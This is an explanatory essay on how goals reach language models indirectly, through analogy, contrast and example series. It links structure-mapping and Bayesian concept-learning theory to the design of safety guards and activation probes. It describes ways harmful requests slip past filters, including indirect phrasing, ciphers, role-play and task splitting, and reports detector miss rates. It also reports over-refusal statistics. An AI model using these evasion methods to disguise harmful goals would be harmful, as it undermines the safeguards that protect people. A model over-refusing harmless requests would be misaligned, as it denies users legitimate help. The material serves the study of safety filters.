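# Harmful goals conveyed to language models by analogy, contrast and sequence

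## What it means to convey a goal without stating it

A large language model is a program, built from a large amount of text, that answers or continues what a person writes to it. Usually the person states what they want, as in "How do I remove red wine from a tablecloth?" But people also convey goals, both to each other and to language models, by giving a comparison or a few examples and relying on the recipient to infer what they mean.

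The habit is nearly always harmless. It matters for safety because the companies that run these models try to keep them from helping with violence, fraud or computer break-ins, partly by training and partly with filters that look for harmful requests. A harmful request is harder for these filters to detect when no sentence in the prompt (the text a person submits) contains it.

### One goal, three indirect forms

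A person who wants to remove the wine stain can convey that goal without stating it. An analogy would be "A sponge is to chalk on a blackboard as what is to red wine on a tablecloth?" A contrast would be "For the red wine on this tablecloth I want what a sponge does to chalk on a blackboard, not what a coat of paint does to it." A sequence to continue would be "Chalk on a blackboard, wet sponge. Mud on a boot, stiff brush. Varnish on a fingernail, acetone. Red wine on a tablecloth, ..." None of the three contains the word "remove" or a synonym.

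In the analogy, the sponge and the chalk belong to the base, the familiar case, and the wine and the tablecloth belong to the target, the case the person cares about. The question leaves out both the answer and the relation that would lead to it, which has the form "X removes Y from Z". In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) distinguished relations from attributes by the number of arguments they take. LARGE(x) describes one thing, so it is an attribute, while COLLIDE(x, y) links two things, so it is a relation. An analogy keeps relations and drops attributes, so it makes no difference that a sponge is soft or a blackboard black. In Gentner's arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

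The relation need not have a ready name. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people given "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" and a blank choose "fox", because a fox stands to a wolf roughly as a donkey stands to a horse. They use structural alignment, matching the things that play the same role in each pair, and then fill the blank with a candidate inference, which is a guess carried over from the first pair (the base) and can be wrong.

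The contrast does not state how its two examples differ. A sponge and a coat of paint both make the chalk disappear from view, but the sponge takes it off the board and the paint only covers it. A reader who notices this alignable difference, a difference on a role that both cases share, knows that dyeing the tablecloth red would not meet the goal. Kepler argued this way in 1609. He likened the power by which the sun moves the planets to light, but said it was unlike odours, which use up their source as they spread. Gentner and Markman (1997) count the odours as a "near-miss", a term from Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching concepts to machines. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) explain in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that the term means a negative example very similar to a positive one, ideally with a single difference, such as a false arch beside a true one.

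The series is the barest of the three, with no question or verb, only a pattern with its last item missing. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, works from similar requests. When a user types 123-45-6789 beside 123456789, it reformats the rest of the column. Its inventor, Sumit Gulwani, explained to Gantenbein in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* that an example can be ambiguous. If somebody turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R.", the R may come from either name. Flash Fill generates millions of small programs that might do the job and ranks them to find the most likely one. A second example, such as turning "Ada Byron" into "Byron, A.", would resolve the ambiguity, because the A can only come from the first name.

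Philosophers of language use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. She has not said that she isn't going, but Alan infers it from his question, her reply and the background knowledge that a party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have conveyed something else, so the words alone do not determine the message. Barb can also cancel the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early. A speaker who has only implied something can still deny meaning it. H. P. Grice, who introduced the term, applied it only to statements, but speakers can also imply things with questions and commands in much the same way.

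A request's explicitness, meaning how directly it states its aim, is independent of whether that aim is harmful. The wine series is harmless but about as inexplicit as a request can get, and many dangerous requests state their aim bluntly. A filter that treated indirectness as suspicious would block harmless requests from schoolteachers, crossword solvers and many Excel users.

### Other ways of hiding a goal

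Ciphers and code words are other ways to get a harmful request past a filter. A cipher replaces the letters of the request, and a code word replaces a revealing noun. In both cases, anyone with the key can restore the original sentence, which states the goal.

Role-play states the goal openly but presents it as part of a game or a novel, so there is nothing to decode. In *XSTest*, a set of test prompts for catching models that refuse too much, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) mention this disguise as a reason why a developer might accept some needless refusals of fictional requests.

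Splitting a task into parts comes closest to the indirect forms, since the model has to infer what the parts add up to. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models almost always avoided fulfilling harmful requests that appeared verbatim in a long text, but were much less reliable when the same aims were scattered in fragments. Still, the fragments together contain the aim, whereas the word "remove" appears nowhere in the sponge analogy and the reader has to supply it from knowing what sponges are for.

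In practice the tricks combine, as when an analogy sits inside a story. This makes each one harder to measure, because a test that mixes them cannot show which one got past the filter.

### The safeguards

The traditional safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) relays the criticism that the resulting safety can be shallow and brittle, more a habit of refusing than a robust property of what the model writes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) judge current training methods not robust enough to rely on alone, so they turn to extra systems that monitor for harmful requests while the model is in use.

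One such system is a guard, a separate model that reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, tested 18 guards. A typical guard compares the text with a list of risk categories. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, checks whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost.

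An activation probe is far cheaper. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text, and since the model has to compute them anyway, the only added work is the probe's own. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w, averages the results over the n tokens, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

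score = σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b)

Here σ is the squeezing function. The system intervenes if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Google has put probes for cyber-attack requests into the public versions of its Gemini model.

A probe can complement refusal training because recognising harm and refusing to help are separate events inside a model. In an experiment in *SafeDepth* (2026), the model's internal state at layer 20 already leaned towards danger on 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model still answered harmfully. Refusal training had failed in those cases, but a probe would have had a signal to detect.

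Developers can also check the answer instead of the request, an option that bears directly on unstated goals.

### Recall, false positives and thresholds

Two numbers describe how well a detector works: recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Both depend on the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores 10 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags 6 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones, so its recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 2%. At 0.5, it flags 9 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 12%. Because the same detector can produce either result, a recall figure is of very little use without the false positive rate.

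A small false positive rate can also produce many false alarms, because most requests are harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a rate of 5% means about 50,000 false alarms. If each alarm blocks an answer, this leads to over-refusal, where the system turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Published results differ considerably between detectors. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On a separate test set, their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor that ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one about 96% of the time, but caught only 64% of harmful cases when its false-alarm rate was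 capped at 5%, and 74% when it was capped at 10%.

A monitor's recall on one kind of harmful request may not carry over to another. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports results for robot instructions that implied harm. People recognized the intent in 82% of one set, while a probe used as a monitor flagged 12 to 16% of harmful instructions.

### Same words, same relations

A detector that does well on stated requests might do badly on implied ones, possibly because it has learned to recognize words associated with harm. Lexical detection judges a request by its words and phrases, while relational detection judges it by who would do what to whom and for what purpose, regardless of wording.

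A new request can share one of the two with a forbidden request without sharing the other. For example, an operator might forbid advice on getting wine out of tablecloths. The forbidden request is "How do I remove red wine from a tablecloth?", and the grid sorts new requests by what they share with the forbidden one.

| | Same relations | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Same words** | "How do I remove red wine from a tablecloth?" Both kinds of detector flag it, correctly. | "How do I remove a tablecloth from under red wine?" A lexical detector raises a false alarm. |
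| **Different words** | "A sponge is to chalk on a blackboard as what is to Merlot on white linen?" A lexical detector misses it. | "When does the library open?" Both let it through, correctly. |

The layout adapts one by Gentner and Markman, who sorted comparisons by how many attributes and how many relations the two sides share. The top right cell corresponds to their "mere-appearance" match, such as a planet and a round ball, and the bottom left corresponds to analogy. They treat these distinctions as matters of degree, and how many words the two sides share is also a matter of degree. A lexical detector could catch an analogy that kept the words "red wine" and "tablecloth".

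The best-known example in the top right cell is "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program that shares its verb with violent requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe contrasts, including "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For GPT-4 the figures were 6.4% and 2%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Both models date from 2023, and the gap between them suggests that the fault can be fixed. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned in the standard way refused the Python question. When trained to reflect on a query first, the model identified the question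 as one about programming and answered it.

Newer designs still show traces of the lexical approach. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has instructions to weigh the strongest safe and unsafe readings of a prompt, which goes well beyond spotting words. But when it labels a prompt unsafe, it must also list the "exact unsafe words or phrases". It is hard to see what it could list for the Merlot question under the imaginary ban.

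In the Python example, killing a process and killing a person do share a relation at an abstract enough level, since in both cases someone puts an end to something, but they differ in what is ended. *XSTest* has a group of similar prompts, such as one about killing weeds in a garden, where "kill" is literal and only the target makes the request safe. In Gentner's theory, people discard attributes when they interpret an analogy, but a safety detector has to track what fills each role as well as the relation, because killing a person is harmful and killing a weed is not.

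The bottom left cell holds two different kinds of request. Some are paraphrases. Gentner and Markman point out that "Jupiter travels slower than Mercury" and "Jupiter's rate of motion is lower than Mercury's" express the same relation. A detector trained on enough rewordings might handle these without working out who does what to whom. The Merlot question is harder because the stated relation holds between other objects, and the reader has to transfer it. The trick with the tablecloth tests the same ability by keeping the words the same while the roles change. A detector that handles paraphrases but fails on the other two has only learned to ignore wording. Success on all three would be better evidence that it represents relations, though not proof, since a test set may contain unnoticed shortcuts.

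Working out what a prompt conveys may matter less if a checker judges the answer. If a model has understood the Merlot analogy, its reply will probably explain how to get the stain out, which puts the goal in plain words. The Python question also becomes easier. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), the model drafts an answer and checks it for safety before replying, and a draft about ending a computer program is plainly innocent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes its version of this approach as a move from "input-intent judgment" to an "output-safety objective". But an answer can be as inexplicit as a question, since the whole reply to the Merlot question might be "salt". *SentGuard* (2026) tells its checker to judge only the reply, but shows it the user's query as well.

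## How analogy and contrast supply a missing term

A reader must find a relation that is missing from the Merlot question before answering "salt". The best-developed account of how people do this is structure-mapping theory, which Gentner proposed in the 1983 paper that separated relations from attributes. According to the theory, people match two descriptions by their internal structure and then use the first to fill in whatever the second lacks.

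### Which facts carry over

A description can contain objects, attributes and relations such as ATTRACT(sun, planet). It can also contain relations between statements, such as CAUSE[ATTRACT(sun, planet), REVOLVE-AROUND(planet, sun)], which Gentner calls higher-order relations. An object has order 0, and a statement's order is one more than the highest order among its arguments, so the ATTRACT statement is first-order and the CAUSE statement is second-order.

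Structural alignment has to obey two rules. One-to-one correspondence means that each item in the base has at most one partner in the target, and vice versa. In Rutherford's analogy between the solar system and the hydrogen atom, the sun can correspond to the nucleus or to the electron, but not to both. Parallel connectivity means that two relations can correspond only if their arguments do too. Matching "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus" therefore pairs the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus, regardless of how little they look alike.

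The two rules still allow too much to carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. These two facts have the same form, but people carry only the first over to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Mass, distance and attraction are related by the equation F = G·M·m/R², and together they determine which body revolves around the other. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of this system. The atom has a system with the same structure, with electrical attraction in place of gravity.

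Gentner and Clement (1988) describe a test of this preference in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*. Participants read about extraterrestrial creatures (the base) and robots that explore planets (the target). Both periodically went dormant, and both could function in only one kind of place. One of the two facts had the same cause in both stories, such as a lack of resources, while the other had different causes. When asked to choose which fact contributed more to the analogy, participants more often chose the one with the shared cause, even though both facts matched equally well.

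The evidence that people drop attributes is weaker. In another of their experiments, attributes made up 38% of the terms people used to describe individual objects and 31% of the terms they used to interpret metaphors about the same objects. The share of relational terms hardly changed (39% and 37%). People seem to drop some attributes when they interpret a metaphor, but not all of them.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

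Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program called SME. It receives two descriptions as lists of objects and statements, and has no other information about either subject.

In their simplest example, the base is water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and the target is heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The water description includes a difference in pressure, a flow, and a CAUSE statement linking them. It also states that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid with a flat top, but the CAUSE statement doesn't use these facts. The heat description includes a difference in temperature and a flow of heat, but no CAUSE statement linking them.

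SME begins by finding local matches, pairing each statement in the base with any statement in the target that uses the same relation, and then pairing their arguments. GREATER can match only GREATER, but different quantities can match each other. The pressure in the beaker can match the temperature of the coffee, and so can the beaker's diameter, because the diameters are also compared using GREATER. Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with rules that also admit attributes, which let water match coffee, since both are liquids. The program found 14 local matches, many of which conflicted.

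Next, SME starts from the top of each matched structure and builds clusters of matches that pair objects consistently. It then merges clusters that fall under the same statement in the base. The pressure match and the flow match both fall under CAUSE, so it merges them. Finally, it adds any other cluster that doesn't conflict, until each global interpretation is as large as the rules permit. This example has three interpretations. The first pairs pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat, the second pairs diameter with temperature, and the third pairs water with coffee.

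SME generates candidate inferences before it computes the scores. It looks for base statements that connect to the matched part but have no counterpart in the target, and copies them to the target, substituting the target's objects. In the pressure interpretation, it copies CAUSE, which yields the conclusion that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. The other two interpretations produce no inferences.

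Sometimes the missing statement mentions an object that has no counterpart. SME then creates a placeholder, such as "whatever plays the part of the pipe". PHINEAS, a program that used SME to learn physics, inferred that heat must travel along some path, then used its other knowledge to infer that physical contact or immersion would probably provide one. Physicists once reasoned similarly that light must travel through a medium, the ether, because other waves need one, but the ether turned out not to exist.

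Scoring is the last step. A match between two statements gets 0.5 points of evidence if they have the same relation, and every match passes 80% of its evidence down to the matches between its arguments. Matches between objects deep inside a large shared structure therefore gain evidence from all the matches above them. The match between beaker and coffee reaches 0.93 because both take part in several matched statements, while the match between pipe and bar, which appear only in the flow, reaches 0.63. The score of an interpretation is the sum of its matches' scores. The pressure interpretation scores well above the diameter interpretation, at 3.94, and the one that matches water to coffee, at 2.44. For the solar system and the atom, the standard reading scores 6.03. A reading that matches the difference in temperature to the atom's difference in mass scores 4.04, and one that matches the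 sun's mass to the electron's scores 1.87.

SME's scores also agreed fairly well with human judgement on short stories. In one story, a hawk placates a hunter by giving him feathers. SME scored its match with a story about a country that placates its attacker by selling it computers at 22.4, and its match with a story about an eagle and a sportsman at 16.8. People also rated the first kind of analogy as sounder, although surface similarity matters more when they have to recall a story.

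### Pruning an essay

Suppose a user writes to a language model, "A gardener prunes a rose so that it flowers more. Do that for my essay." Nobody can literally prune an essay, and the user doesn't say what the essay should gain.

The sentence is too thin to align by itself, so the reader has to add some background. Pruning takes off weak shoots, which compete with the strong ones, and the strong ones carry the flowers. Essays have weak passages that distract from the good ones. One way of writing this out is:

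| | Rose (base) | Essay (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WORK-ON(gardener, rose) | WORK-ON(model, essay) |
| 2 | HINDER(weak shoots, strong shoots) | HINDER(weak passages, strong passages) |
| 3 | DEPEND-ON(FLOWERING(rose), strong shoots) | DEPEND-ON(STRENGTH(essay), strong passages) |
| 4 | CUT(gardener, weak shoots) | missing |
| 5 | RAISE(gardener, FLOWERING(rose)) | missing |
| 6 | CAUSE[AND(2, 3, 4), 5] | missing |

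Rows 1 to 3 match because they use the same relations on both sides, so their arguments pair up: gardener with model, rose with essay, weak shoots with weak passages, and strong shoots with strong passages. FLOWERING pairs with STRENGTH, just as pressure paired with temperature. The rose's thorns are not in any of these relations, so they are not part of the analogy.

None of the pairings conflict. Rows 2 and 3 form one cluster because both hang from the CAUSE statement in row 6, and row 1 can join them because it also pairs the rose with the essay. Row 6 therefore reaches into the matched part while some of its pieces have no counterpart, which is the condition for a candidate inference. With the substitutions made, the copied pieces read:

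CUT(model, weak passages)

RAISE(model, STRENGTH(essay))

The copied CAUSE relation links cutting the weak passages to making the essay stronger. "Do that" turns the statement into a request, and the effect, a stronger essay, becomes the goal.

At least one other reading is possible. People call ornate prose "flowery", so a reader might take flowering more to mean becoming more florid. Suppose the description of the essay also contained DEPEND-ON(ORNATENESS(essay), adjectives). Row 3 of the rose could match that statement, but strong shoots would then correspond to adjectives, while row 2 pairs them with strong passages. Because correspondences must be one-to-one, the florid reading can't include the row 2 match, so it scores lower, for the same reason that diameter lost to pressure.

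### Changing the words and changing the relations

Now compare three variants of the first sentence, each followed by "Do that for my essay."

"A choirmaster drops the flat singers so that the choir sounds better" shares no content words with the original. But flat singers hinder the good ones by pulling them off pitch, the choir's sound depends on the good ones, and dropping the flat ones improves the sound. So the inferred goal is still to cut the weak passages to strengthen the essay.

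"A rose flowers more, so a gardener prunes it" keeps all the content words of the original but reverses the causal relation, making abundant growth the reason for cutting instead of its result. A model that followed this version would shorten an overlong essay, and might well cut lively passages that the original request was meant to protect.

"A gardener feeds a rose so that it flowers more." Only one of the ten words has changed. The purpose is the same, but the means is now the opposite, so the model should add material.

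The choir request, not the feeding request, matches the pruning request in what it asks the model to do. A lexical detector, which compares wording, would rate the feeding request as nearly a copy of the pruning request and the choir request as unrelated to it.

Matching is harder than the choir example suggests. Taking sap from a shoot and pulling a singer off pitch are different events, and they match only because both would be written as HINDER in the descriptions above. Gentner requires relations to be identical because a rule that accepted similar ones would have to define similarity between relations, then between their components, and so on. She proposes breaking similar relations down until some of their components are identical. Falkenhainer and colleagues tried removing the requirement altogether. On the water and heat example, the number of local matches rose from 14 to 74 and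 the number of interpretations from three to 26, four of which tied for first place. In one inference, how liquid the coffee was was compared with the diameter of the ice cube.

They were also exploring a compromise called minimal ascension, in which two relations can match if they are both kinds of some more general relation, with a lower score the higher that relation is in the hierarchy. The relations in the choir and rose examples could then match as kinds of HINDER. Somebody would still have to supply the hierarchy and write down the right facts. One PHINEAS problem took SME 53 minutes with a flat list of facts and 34 seconds with a more structured description. Much of the work of understanding an analogy is deciding how to describe the two cases before alignment starts, and SME doesn't model that.

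### What a contrast adds

Contrasts also depend on alignment. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that people compare similar things by the same process they use for far-fetched analogies. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, distinguish alignable differences, which occur at corresponding points in the two cases, from nonalignable ones, which are unconnected to the shared structure.

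In the request "Do for my essay what pruning does for a rose, not what feeding does," pruning and feeding share a gardener, a rose and the extra flowers that result. They differ only in that pruning takes something away and feeding adds something. This is an alignable difference, and from it the model can infer that it should improve the essay by cutting.

The contrast also draws attention to what the two cases share. In *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, Markman and Gentner (1993) predict that comparing two things leads people to attend to their matching relations. Here the user has varied the means and kept the end fixed, which makes it more likely that they care about the end (more flowers, or a stronger essay). The analogy alone gave the reader less reason to think so.

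If the user had written "not what painting does for a fence", the contrast would have helped much less. Thorns have no counterpart on a fence, so they are a nonalignable difference. A reader can force an alignment by contrasting the pruner's removing with the painter's covering, but nothing in the comparison favours that difference over the tools or the season. This fits a prediction that Gentner and Markman call counterintuitive in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*: people should find it easier to name differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones, especially alignable differences.

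A contrast between similar examples can still be ambiguous. Pruning a rose and clipping a hedge both remove growth, but a pruner selects weak shoots to encourage flowers, while a clipper cuts whatever sticks out to make a neat outline. So "Prune it, don't clip it" might be about how to choose the cuts or what they are for. Winston's near-misses avoid this problem by differing in only one respect, but people writing to a chatbot rarely choose their examples so carefully.

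### Where the reader's goal comes in

Everything so far has depended on the form of the two descriptions, but Keith Holyoak's pragmatic account of 1985 starts from the reasoner's goal. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". In his account, a similarity is structural if it affects whether the reasoner can reach the goal, and superficial otherwise.

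Suppose the user has already said that the draft has 1,400 words and the limit is 1,000. The relevant fact about pruning is then that it leaves a smaller plant, and the flowers hardly matter. The sentence about the rose is the same, but the word limit changes what the user means by it, and a reader who ignored the limit would give a poor answer.

Gentner and Clement object that the strong form of this account works only if a goal is already given. It could not explain how people understand an analogy that comes without context, or one whose point is unrelated to their current aims. It also does not allow for surprising results, which would rule out many creative uses of analogy, such as scientific discovery. And it gives no way to distinguish an irrelevant analogy from an unsound one. In their view, people often interpret the analogy first and then infer the speaker's plans and goals from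 it.

This objection is serious for requests with an unstated aim, because the aim is what the reader is trying to find. But it doesn't refute the pragmatic account. A reader of the rose request already knows that people usually want their essays to be better, which is a vague goal. Gentner and Clement also acknowledge that Holyoak intended the account only for problem solving, where the reasoner has a goal from the start.

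Holyoak and Paul Thagard later gave structure a larger role. Their 1989 model, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine (ACME), treats alignment as constraint satisfaction. It represents every possible pairing as a unit in a network. Pairings that support each other, such as rose with essay and weak shoots with weak passages, raise each other's activation, and rival pairings lower it. Similarity of meaning and relevance to the goal also raise a unit's activation. The network then settles into a state that satisfies most of these pressures but can override any one of them. One-to-one correspondence, an absolute rule in SME, is a strong pressure in ACME.

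The two camps also disagree about when goals affect analogical reasoning. Falkenhainer and colleagues hold that goals influence which base comes to mind and which finished interpretation the reasoner uses, but not the alignment itself. In *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, Spellman and Holyoak (1996) argue that goals act at all three points. Their three experiments used pairs of cases in which some elements had more than one structurally acceptable partner, so structure alone could not determine the match. If people's goals affect alignment, the effect should appear in such cases.

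The gap has narrowed since. In a 2025 overview, Gentner reports general agreement that people align relations and match objects by their roles, and lists relevance to the goal as a test that sometimes applies to the result. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), who extended SME, note that one-to-one matching and systematicity hold across a surprisingly broad range of mental tasks. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022) still depart from all-or-nothing matching in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, where they treat the mapping as probabilistic.

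For a filter processing the essay request, the timing probably matters less than the role both camps give to context. On either view, the 1,000-word limit can change the inferred goal, and a filter given only the sentence about the rose would miss any such change.

### When several mappings fit

SME returns every global interpretation that satisfies its rules, and sometimes more than one is worth keeping. Falkenhainer and colleagues discuss a comparison between baseball's National League and American League. National League pitchers also batted at the time, so they resembled both the pitcher and the designated hitter in the American League. SME would produce one interpretation for defence and another for offence, and Falkenhainer and colleagues suggest that a later step could keep both.

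The best reading also depends on what the target contains. In the water and heat example, the width of the beaker didn't matter. It would have mattered if the target had been a metal ball and a marble that differ in how much heat they can hold, because a wider container holds more water.

The request about the rose has several defensible readings:

- Cut the weak passages so that the essay gets stronger.
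- Make the whole essay shorter, since a pruned rose is a smaller rose.
- Cut it back hard now so that the next draft can grow better, since gardeners often prune with the next season in mind.
- Make it more florid.

The first three readings all involve cutting, but they differ in which parts to cut and why. A model that cut the weakest paragraphs would satisfy most users under any of the three, so the next step is less uncertain than the full goal. Only the florid reading implies a different action, and it has the least structural support.

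Facts about the essay can eliminate some of these readings. In Gentner's overview, an inference must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is known about the target and, if there is a goal, must be relevant to it. If the essay is 300 words long and the teacher wants at least 500, the second reading is probably wrong. If the essay is due in an hour, the third is probably wrong too.

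SME's scores rank interpretations and were never meant to measure the uncertainty that remains. An early version scaled the scores of all the interpretations to add up to 1, as probabilities do. Falkenhainer and colleagues dropped this, partly because of rounding errors and partly because it prevented them from comparing different bases, and they state that the weights carry no probabilistic information about either case. The standard reading of the atom scores 6.03 and its rival 4.04, which ranks the standard reading higher but doesn't mean it is 60% likely.

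A filter deciding whether to block a request needs at least a rough probability that the user wants a particular thing. The structure of an analogy or contrast can narrow and rank the candidates, but the probability has to come from other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or experience of what people usually ask for. For example, hardly anybody who asks for an essay to be pruned like a rose wants more adjectives in it, but a reader knows this mainly from experience with people who write essays.

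## How a sequence or a hint conveys a rule

Unlike structure-mapping scores, Bayesian models provide probabilities. They also apply to requests that contain no parallel case, such as a bare list of examples or a hint.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study lists of examples. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees one or more numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept.

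Eight people played, rating 30 test numbers on each trial. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. Other rules also fit those four numbers, which are all even and all below 80.

Tenenbaum explains the change with Bayes' rule. After n examples, the probability of a rule h is proportional to

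prior(h) × (1/size of h)ⁿ

if h accepts all the examples, and is zero if it doesn't. The prior is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand, and the size is how many numbers it accepts. The second factor is the chance of getting exactly these examples if the program draws each one at random from the numbers that the rule accepts. Narrow rules therefore gain on broad ones, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

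The rule "powers of two from 2 to 64" accepts six numbers, and the rule "even numbers" accepts 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100. If an example is drawn at random from the numbers a rule accepts, 16 has a probability of 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, so seeing 16 favours powers of two by about 8.3 to 1. Each further power of two multiplies this ratio by 8.3, so after four examples it is about 4,800 to 1, because a program that accepted all even numbers would hardly ever produce four powers of two in a row.

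Now suppose that the player began by thinking even numbers 50 times as likely as powers of two, and considered no other rules:

| Examples | Evidence for powers of two | Odds including the prior | Chance that the program accepts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 6 to 1 for even numbers | 86% |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 for powers of two | 42% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 12 to 1 for powers of two | 8% |
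| 16, 8, 2, 64 | about 4,800 to 1 | 96 to 1 for powers of two | 1% |

The last column averages over the two rules. The program accepts 10 only if the rule is "even numbers", since 10 is not a power of two. Because of this averaging, the model's answers, like people's, start out vague and become all-or-nothing.

The size principle alone can't explain which rule people guess. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only the four examples, so the principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People still don't guess it, because it is so contrived, and only a low prior can express that. Tenenbaum set the priors by hand, giving half the total probability to mathematical rules and half to ranges of consecutive numbers.

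The model's predictions matched people's ratings well (R² = 0.91). The fit fell to 0.74 without the size principle and to 0.47 without the averaging. This is modest evidence, since the experiment had eight players and the model had two adjustable parameters, but a version of the model also fitted the results of an experiment on learning new words from photographs (R² = 0.98).

### When four examples are not enough

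Tenenbaum also showed people 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule. "Numbers from 16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "numbers from 15 to 24" covers ten, so the four examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Several other ranges fit about as well, so people's ratings faded with distance from the examples instead of dropping to zero at a boundary. Four examples settled the rule in one case but not the other because the result depends mostly on how much narrower the best rule is than its nearest rival.

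The same reasoning applies to the series about chalk, mud, varnish and red wine, though nobody can count exactly how many items fit each rule. One rule is "something that removes the first thing from the second", and a broader one is "any household item that people use on the second thing". If one in ten of the items that fit the broader rule would remove the first thing, each completed line favours the removal rule by 10 to 1, and the three together favour it by 1,000 to 1. A filter that checked each line separately would never find more than 10 to 1 in favour of the removal rule.

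### Examples chosen to teach

The size principle depends on where the examples come from. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are strong evidence when the program picks them as examples of its rule. If the player picks them instead and the program only answers yes or no, four yeses leave the odds at 50 to 1 for even numbers, because both rules guarantee those answers.

A helpful teacher's examples are more informative than random ones. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who picks examples that will lead the learner to the right rule, and a learner who knows this:

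P_teacher(examples | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | examples)^α

P_learner(rule | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | rule) × prior(rule)

The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples, and Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so one way to solve them is to start with random examples and alternate between the two equations until the results stop changing.

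In the number game, with equal priors on the same two rules, a 16 drawn at random favours powers of two by 8.3 to 1. But a teacher of even numbers would avoid 16 because it would mislead the learner, and would show a number like 10 instead. After one round of the equations, this teacher picks 16 only 0.24% of the time, while a teacher of powers of two picks it one time in six, which raises the ratio to 69 to 1. A second round raises it to about 520 to 1. In the limit, the teacher of even numbers never shows a power of two, so a single example is enough to identify the rule.

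People do seem to choose and read examples this way. In one experiment, participants saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help someone else locate it. When they marked points inside it, they strongly preferred the corners. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. In another experiment, people saw three lines as examples of a category and judged which other lines belonged to it. They accepted a narrower range of lengths if they believed a teacher had chosen the examples than if they believed the examples were random.

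Someone who writes a series for a chatbot, such as sponge, brush and acetone, usually chooses the items to convey a rule, as a teacher chooses examples. A reader who assumes the writer chose them for a purpose can therefore infer the rule from fewer items than a reader who treats them as a random sample.

### A series with several good answers

Even well-chosen examples can have more than one sensible continuation. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell explored this with Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters. Mitchell (2001) explains in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* that most people who learn that abc changes to abd say that ijk should change to ijl. The answer ijd also fits, if the rule is to replace the last letter with d. So does leaving ijk alone, if the rule is to replace every c with d.

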